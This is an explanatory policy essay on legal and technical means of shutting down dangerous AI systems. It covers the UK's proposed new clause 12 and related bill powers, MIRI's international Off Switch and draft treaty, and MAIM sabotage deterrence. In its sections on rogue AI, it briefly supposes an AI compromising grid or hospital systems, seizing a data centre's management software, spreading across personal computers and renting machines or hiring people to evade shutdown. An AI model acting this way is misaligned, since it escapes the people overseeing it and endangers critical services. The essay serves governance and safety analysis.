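UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". That means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there is a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system, broadly one that an essential service depends on
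- an AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether by acting on its own or because a person used it that way
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of these:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant damage to the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
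- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The minister could therefore act before the catastrophe, but only once a computer system had been compromised. An attack by human hackers using a model would count, though the American bill probably doesn't cover such attacks. Helping someone design a pathogen would not count unless the model had also compromised a computer system.

The two tests of likelihood are easy to conflate. Suppose officials are 60% sure that an AI system is behind a break-in at the electricity grid, and think such a break-in has a 25% chance of causing widespread blackouts. Neither "reasonable grounds" nor "reasonable likelihood" sets a percentage, so a minister might well say that both tests are met, even though the chance of widespread blackouts caused by the AI system is only 15%.

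The clause also applies only to AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model that a company is still testing privately fits neither description. If OpenAI's July tests had run in a British data centre, the minister might have had no power to stop them.

If passed, the clause would allow a minister to create the power through regulations. Until the minister had written them, the power would not be available in an emergency.

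### Equipment, exercises and rules for restarting

The regulations would have to place four kinds of duty on data centres that train or run AI:

- having the technical equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- keeping a secure communication channel for the minister's orders
- holding regular emergency exercises
- following set steps before reopening, including a report on the incident and measures to prevent another

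A power to order a shutdown works only if the order arrives, staff believe it and the site can carry it out. The secure channel makes it harder for a criminal to close a data centre with a forged order, and it saves the operator from phoning round to verify a real one. Through an exercise, officials can learn before an emergency whether the order reaches someone with authority at three in the morning, how long the machines take to stop, whether backup generators keep them running after staff cut the mains, and which customers lose service.

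The clause calls only for exercises that ensure an operator can receive an order safely and implement it. A telephone drill might satisfy the regulations, but it would not show whether the machines stop. Shutting them down during the exercise would show this, but it would cause a small outage each time.

The restart rules in new clause 12 address a problem Anthropic faced in June, when the department that had stopped its models also decided in private the conditions for restoring them. Under the clause, the operator would know in advance that it had to report what had happened and put preventive measures in place. However, the clause does not specify who decides whether those measures are good enough. It also places these duties on the data centre's operator, who may only be renting machines to the AI developer and be unable to repair the model. Unless the regulations allowed a partial restart,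 every other customer in the building would have to wait for the developer to repair it.

Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence. The regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister chose, close the premises and turn off the systems if the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to. The government could then shut down the systems itself, whereas Commerce had to rely on Anthropic.

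### Parliament and the High Court

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament could embarrass the minister, but the clause gives it no vote to end the shutdown, and the order has no expiry date. The clause makes no exception for secret information, although a full account of how an AI system got into the grid might help the next attacker. Another proposed amendment to the bill, on threats from foreign powers, offers a possible solution, under which ministers would send whatever they could not publish to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

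The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. Read literally, though, the clause gives operators this route only when officials use the enforcement powers, such as entering the building and turning off the machines. An operator who obeys the original order could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a government decision, but judicial review mostly tests whether a decision was lawful and rarely leads to compensation. An operator who cooperated could therefore have weaker rights than one who resisted, which the drafters probably did not intend. The regulations could correct this by giving both the same right.

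### Everyone else in the building

Many data centres serve large numbers of unrelated customers. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the Commons debate on 16 June, in which Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Public bodies including the tax authority and the National Health Service have long-term agreements for cloud services. Both companies spread their work over several sites, so closing one site would not stop all of it. Customers at that site who had paid for a backup elsewhere could switch to it, and the rest would lose service.

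Shutting down a data centre could be very expensive. MPs heard that a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the company and its suppliers between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. An orderly shutdown should do less damage than an attack, but a shared data centre serves far more organisations than one carmaker does.

Closing a big enough site could cause "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services", the first harm listed in the clause's definition of catastrophic risk. Yet the clause does not require the minister to weigh that disruption or to show that the order is proportionate. It does let the minister stop the AI system and leave the data centre open.

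Suppose again that the chance of a blackout is 15%, and use illustrative figures for the harm. A blackout does 100 units of harm. Stopping only the AI system does 10 units and prevents 80% of the harm from a blackout, while closing the whole data centre does 40 and prevents all of it. The expected harm is then 15 units for doing nothing, 13 for stopping only the AI system and 40 for closing the data centre. Stopping only the AI system is the best choice here, and with these figures it is better than closing the data centre however likely a blackout is.

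That changes if the AI system has taken over the site's management software and the narrow stop would prevent only 20% of the harm. Closing the building is then better, but only if the threat is more than 40% likely. At 15%, the minister should neither close the building nor order the narrow stop. The minister therefore needs to know whether a narrower stop would work. Only the operator's engineers are likely to know, and the exercises would be a good time to ask them.

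### What Parliament and the government did with the idea

The Commons never voted on new clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three votes held on 16 June, in which MPs rejected:

- a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology, by 255 to 77
- a register of states that threaten British networks, by 258 to 151
- a ban on sharing data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, by 246 to 162

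The bill then passed its third reading without a vote and went to the House of Lords.

There Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea with an amendment that would have let the government shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres if national security were threatened. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Stopping a system that early would require an earlier trigger than Sobel's new clause 12, which applies only once an important system is already compromised. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that ControlAI backed this amendment as well.

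The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* that the Cabinet Office, the department that leads on AI safety, said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The rejection made either amendment unlikely to become law. Ministers had also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but they were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

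### When the model runs abroad

The Cabinet Office's reason was that blocking access to a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays the BBC's report, also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that cutting off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

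Both are right that a national power has limited reach. If a model running in Virginia attacks the British grid, closing a data centre near London won't stop it unless the attack also uses machines in that data centre. Britain has no general-purpose frontier model developer of its own, so the most capable models come from companies it does not control.

A model developed in California can run in a British data centre, and if that copy is doing the damage, a minister with the power to close the data centre can stop it. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in the UK is what allows the government to regulate them. The Cabinet Office's answer is about cutting off British users' access to a model, not stopping a model that is attacking from within Britain. That answer is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power alone, but a weaker argument against having one.

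New clause 12 also has a gap for attacks launched from Britain on other countries. If a model in a British data centre attacked hospitals in France, the clause would probably not apply unless the model had also compromised a British system, though the data centre's own systems might count.

Many of the MPs in the June debate were more worried about other countries' power to shut technology down. Onwurah cited the American order against Fable 5, issued four days earlier, as proof that a foreign decision could disrupt British plans. Another MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China.

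### Would the bill's existing powers be enough?

The government's bill already contains a power that might be used to close a data centre. Clause 43 lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation to take particular steps when a compromise of its systems puts national security at risk. The bill regulates data centres, and the clause's general terms do not rule out an order to switch off machines.

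In the Lords, the government proposed to widen these powers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September, includes a change that would extend clause 43 to other organisations that provide essential services, or that supply goods and services which essential services cannot do without. These might include an AI developer. A second change would create "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister act when an organisation's use of someone else's products threatens national security. Such a direction could ban a product or require "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities".

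The words about disabling goods plainly cover hardware. If officials found a hidden switch in a foreign company's chips, they could order British data centres to disable those chips. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, describes the plan as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. The power fits a rogue AI system less well, because a developer who rents space in a data centre is the operator's customer, not its supplier, and the chips may be sound. Clause 43 is the more natural power to use against the model.

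| Situation | New clause 12 | Clause 43 and vendor-related directions |
|---|---|---|
| A model in a British data centre breaks into hospital systems and endangers lives | Close the data centre or stop the model | Probably the same, through an order to the operator |
| A power company relies on a model that a hostile state may control, but nothing has gone wrong | Probably no power | Order the company to stop using the model |
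| A model in a foreign data centre attacks the British grid | No power over the foreign site | Order British organisations to disconnect or protect their systems |
| A model helps someone design a pathogen without compromising any system | No power | Doubtful |

On this comparison, the government's own powers reach at least as far as Sobel's clause, but they would come with some limits that his lacks. A vendor-related direction must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must first consult the organisation and the vendor where practicable, unless national security prevents it. Both Houses must approve the regulations that specify who can receive such a direction. In an urgent case, those regulations could take effect at once, but they would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them.

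Secrecy is a bigger weakness, because the minister could forbid the recipient of a vendor-related direction to reveal that it exists. In February a minister assured MPs that some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise directions even when national security required redactions. A more guarded letter nine days later, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026), said the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, but that "alternative options for scrutiny could be used" when national security prevented this. New clause 12 would have required a report within a week every time.

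Organisations' rights of appeal would also be limited. Clement-Jones proposed letting them appeal to a tribunal on the merits, as the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended. Even under his proposal, they could have appealed only against a finding that they had disobeyed a direction or against the resulting fine, not against the direction itself.

A minister facing an emergency could probably use clause 43 to order a data centre to close. But the operator might never have rehearsed a shutdown, might have no secure way to confirm the order, and might dispute whether a power to require particular steps extends to closing its whole business. New clause 12 was valuable mainly for its preparatory measures, and the government could adopt its exercises, secure channels and restart rules without adding a new power to order shutdowns.

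### The October amendment and Burnham's statement

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. In the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model.

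This partly answers the Cabinet Office's objection about models developed abroad, though a company with no staff, assets or customers in Britain would have little reason to obey. Smith fears it would also make developers slower to release models in Britain, and cites research finding that they already delay or withhold 7% of releases there compared with the United States. Inspections could give a minister better evidence for a shutdown but would not give them the power to order one.

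When Smith wrote on 24 October, the bill's last stage for substantive amendments was due two days later. The government still opposed a dedicated kill switch and supported neither Sobel's clause nor Clement-Jones's.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree on the core principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would give a British minister the power to close a data centre or switch off a model. The principle implies that somebody must be able to stop an AI system that has escaped control, but Burnham did not say who in Britain should have this power or what evidence they would need to use it.

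## An international off switch

A British minister cannot close a data centre in Virginia or order a company in Shenzhen to stop training a model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, want governments to prepare an Off Switch, which Barnett and Scher (2025) describe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Using it would begin a Halt, a global moratorium that could last for decades.

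Barnett and Scher favour a Halt because they think that AI far more capable than people, built with today's understanding, would probably cause human extinction. They ask governments only to preserve the option of a Halt. A government that thinks extinction unlikely might still want that option, because the ability to find and stop a large AI project would also help against terrorists. The switch could have several levels, from a short stop on one kind of work to a full moratorium, and the simplest version might cover only the United States.

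### Counting chips and closing factories

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready each part of such a switch is. The table shows the paper's main ratings for hardware.

| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
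| Controlling chip factories | Spotting new factories; closing factories in a way others can verify | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Controlling use | Limiting or switching off chips at the data centre; setting compute limits | Setting capability limits; building chips that can run models but not train them | Controls inside the chip; monitoring personal computers |

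The ratings date from July 2025. Tracking has advanced since then, and Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to prove where their chips are. But in April 2026 Ansari still found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature.

Governments could build a crude switch now, by counting chips, visiting buildings and cutting the power. A selective switch, which would end a forbidden training run but leave a hospital's model working, depends much more on technology that is still unfinished. Ansari thinks treaty partners could settle for hardware that reveals tampering, even if a determined state could still break it. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, with more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material around the world.

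Verifying that chip factories had closed would be easier than monitoring what chips do. Only a few dozen plants make the most advanced chips, and a rival could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium on production, if it came early enough, might delay dangerous AI by decades. It would not affect chips already installed, so each year of production before it began would make it less effective.

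### Questions the researchers leave open

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including who should control the switch. They mention the US government, the United Nations Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders, but don't choose among them. They ask what the chain of command would be, and whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. They also ask how to keep the switch from someone attempting a power grab, or from a misaligned AI trying to shut down its competitors.

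They also leave open when to use it. They call for the right balance between false alarms and missed threats but give no figure. They add that the decision has to rest on forecasts, because a Halt that comes too late is useless.

The earlier rule, which compares the probability of a threat with the ratio of cost to harm, gives little guidance here. If the harm is human extinction, almost any probability is high enough, so a holder who took the rule literally would press the switch at the first plausible warning. A holder who doubted that the switch would work, or feared that someone would abuse it, might never press it.

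### A treaty with two vetoes

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which drafts a full treaty headed by an Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China. The council could make decisions only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body, which would run inspections and monitoring.

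Within 120 days, member states would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. The draft then sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

- up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer needs no permission
- between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing
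- above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for work such as medical technology

The technical body could also pause an approved run if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour, and keep it paused until satisfied that the run was safe.

Read literally, these rules make it easier to prevent a run than to stop one. China's inspector could keep an American run from starting, but once it had started, the United States could veto an order to pause it. The American government would have the most reason to use that veto when the model was turning out to be more powerful than expected, which is also when a pause would matter most.

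### Compute limits and capability limits

Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute, which inspectors can measure in advance. Their ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and would have covered many models already in use in 2025.

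A fixed compute limit becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore lets the technical body lower the limits and bans much of the research that makes training more efficient. That ban would probably be among the hardest parts of the treaty to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research.

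A capability threshold would tie the trigger more directly to the danger. For example, states could agree to halt work on any model able to copy itself to other machines and keep running without help. But testers can check this only once the model exists, and its owner can improve it after testing with further training or better tools. The draft uses a compute limit to determine which training runs may begin, and tests on the finished models help the technical body decide whether that limit is still low enough.

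The draft also focuses on training new models. Scher and colleagues warn that once existing models can do much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Companies already use new models for such research, which is why Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new model this way.

### One disputed warning under four holders

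Suppose a whistleblower reports that a data centre in Brazil with 10,000 H100s is secretly training a forbidden model. Brazil, which belongs to the treaty, replies that the chips are only running an older model for customers. Power readings from outside the building fit both accounts. The table compares four possible holders of the off switch. The times for the two-veto arrangement come from MIRI's draft, and the others are rough illustrations.

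| Holder | Who could order a stop | Who could block the order | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading state, such as the US | Its president | Nobody outside that state | Hours to decide, and days if the chips must run out their licences |
| Two rivals with a veto each | The US and China together | Either of them | At least a day for inspectors to get in, or about six if Brazil has to explain itself first |
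| An international agency | Its director | Nobody at first | Hours to decide, and days to send inspectors |
| A treaty body of 15 states that needs ten votes | Any ten members | Any six members | Hours to weeks |

A single leading state could decide fastest, but Brazil would have nobody to appeal to if the warning was false. Buyers raise the same objection to foreign switches in their chips. If the suspicious data centre were in the leading state, other states could only protest. The leading state could halt its own companies, though Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

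With two vetoes, another member could ask Brazil for an explanation. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could then order an inspection, or it could order one at once without asking for an explanation. Either way, Brazil would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and both Brazil and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. Either step could add days.

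Ten thousand H100s at full speed would pass the forbidden level in a little over a day. After six days they would have done slightly more computing than went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. A better training method could make the new model considerably stronger, but a six-day delay looks tolerable for a cluster of that size. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, would pass the forbidden level in about 15 minutes. No committee could respond in that time, so a site that large would need permanent on-site inspectors.

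An agency with its own emergency power could act without waiting for a vote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). MIRI's draft gives a limited version of this power to the head of the technical body, who could tighten the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A stop order that worked the same way would take effect quickly and expire unless the council approved it.

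But an agency has no police force, and Brazil could refuse to obey it. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

MIRI modelled its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. In MIRI's draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the council agrees to it, so a deadlock blocks it. The convention's rule seems better suited to a disputed warning, because a needless inspection does little harm and may settle the facts. A shutdown does more harm, so it makes sense to require votes in favour.

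### When the suspect holds a veto

If the data centre were in China or the United States, the accused government could veto the inspection. For such cases, Scher and colleagues would let any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence take "Protective Actions" alone, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

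The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but it would apparently need American consent to find that the United States had acted wrongly. So in a dispute between the two most powerful members, either could block the peaceful procedure, and neither would face an independent judgement for using force.

Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that if one country left the treaty, the other could permanently disable its chips. That would let a government stop a rival's training run without bombing the cluster. It would also let either government cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

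### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state might not try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to disable its project before it succeeded.

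The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and eventually on targets unconnected with AI. Every state able to carry out such attacks would be a holder, and none could veto another. In the Brazilian case, a government that believed the whistleblower could attack within hours. The most nervous holder would decide whether an attack happens, just as the most nervous signatory decides whether a licence is granted when any one of five can refuse it.

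The case for intervention then depends on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give "intelligence recursion" as the main example, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They expect a state that achieved this to either pull far ahead of its rivals or lose control of its AI systems.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that anyone could tell when this line is being crossed. AI takes over research gradually, so a company can always present the latest step as small. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge it through spies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections,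 but MIRI points out that this is circular, because without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They also say deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them.

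That comparison is imperfect because everyone notices when a cyberattack blacks out a country, even if they disagree about whether it justifies war, but outsiders may see nothing when a company lets its models work without supervision. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford makes a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence, where the attack itself is the clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM resembles the campaign to stop Iran from building a bomb more than it resembles nuclear retaliation. But a state that acts in advance relies on a forecast, so it needs better evidence than one that responds to an attack.

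Critics also question whether sabotage would work. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can usually restart from a saved copy. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might continue, but think the threat would still slow it down, force it to spend money on protection and make its intentions clear.

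*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat deters leaders only if they already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the standoff temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the standoff as a way to gain some years until states can agree on something more stable.

MIRI proposes moving the trigger much earlier, to the building of advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in large data centres, both of which satellites can detect. States would then be threatening to intervene against activities that are mostly harmless today, and everyone would lose some of the benefits of AI. A later trigger would be closer to the danger and catch less ordinary computing, but it would be hard to observe.

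### If the AI has already escaped

Limits on training come too late for a system that is already spreading. Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear trigger for this kind of emergency. Barnett and colleagues propose tracing the machines a rogue AI is running on, for instance through their internet addresses. They also suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites, so that the AI cannot easily rent more machines or hire people.

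Shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is fairly simple once someone has found it. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could remove one that had spread across personal computers. They list three last resorts for further study: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons that spread through many networks.

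Like the widest shutdowns that Gruetzemacher describes, these measures would disrupt essential services, and they could cut the communications needed to coordinate a response. Some would affect other countries, so a government trying to stop an AI system at home could cause an emergency in a neighbouring state. Under MIRI's draft treaty, states acting alone must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but they do not have to obtain a neighbour's consent.

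### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

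The two governments have published no agreement on what capability, amount of computing or type of incident would oblige either country to stop a model, or on what body could order it to do so.

Scher and colleagues expected any treaty to develop gradually. They suggested starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, then adding secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and setting binding limits only in the third stage. The 2026 talks produced parts of the first two stages. Thresholds might be a reasonable next subject. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities planned by scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, lists carefully defined risk thresholds among the things that competitors could gain from sharing. For now, either government could use the new incident channel to ask about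 a suspicious training run, but neither has publicly committed to answer within a set time or to let anyone inspect the site.
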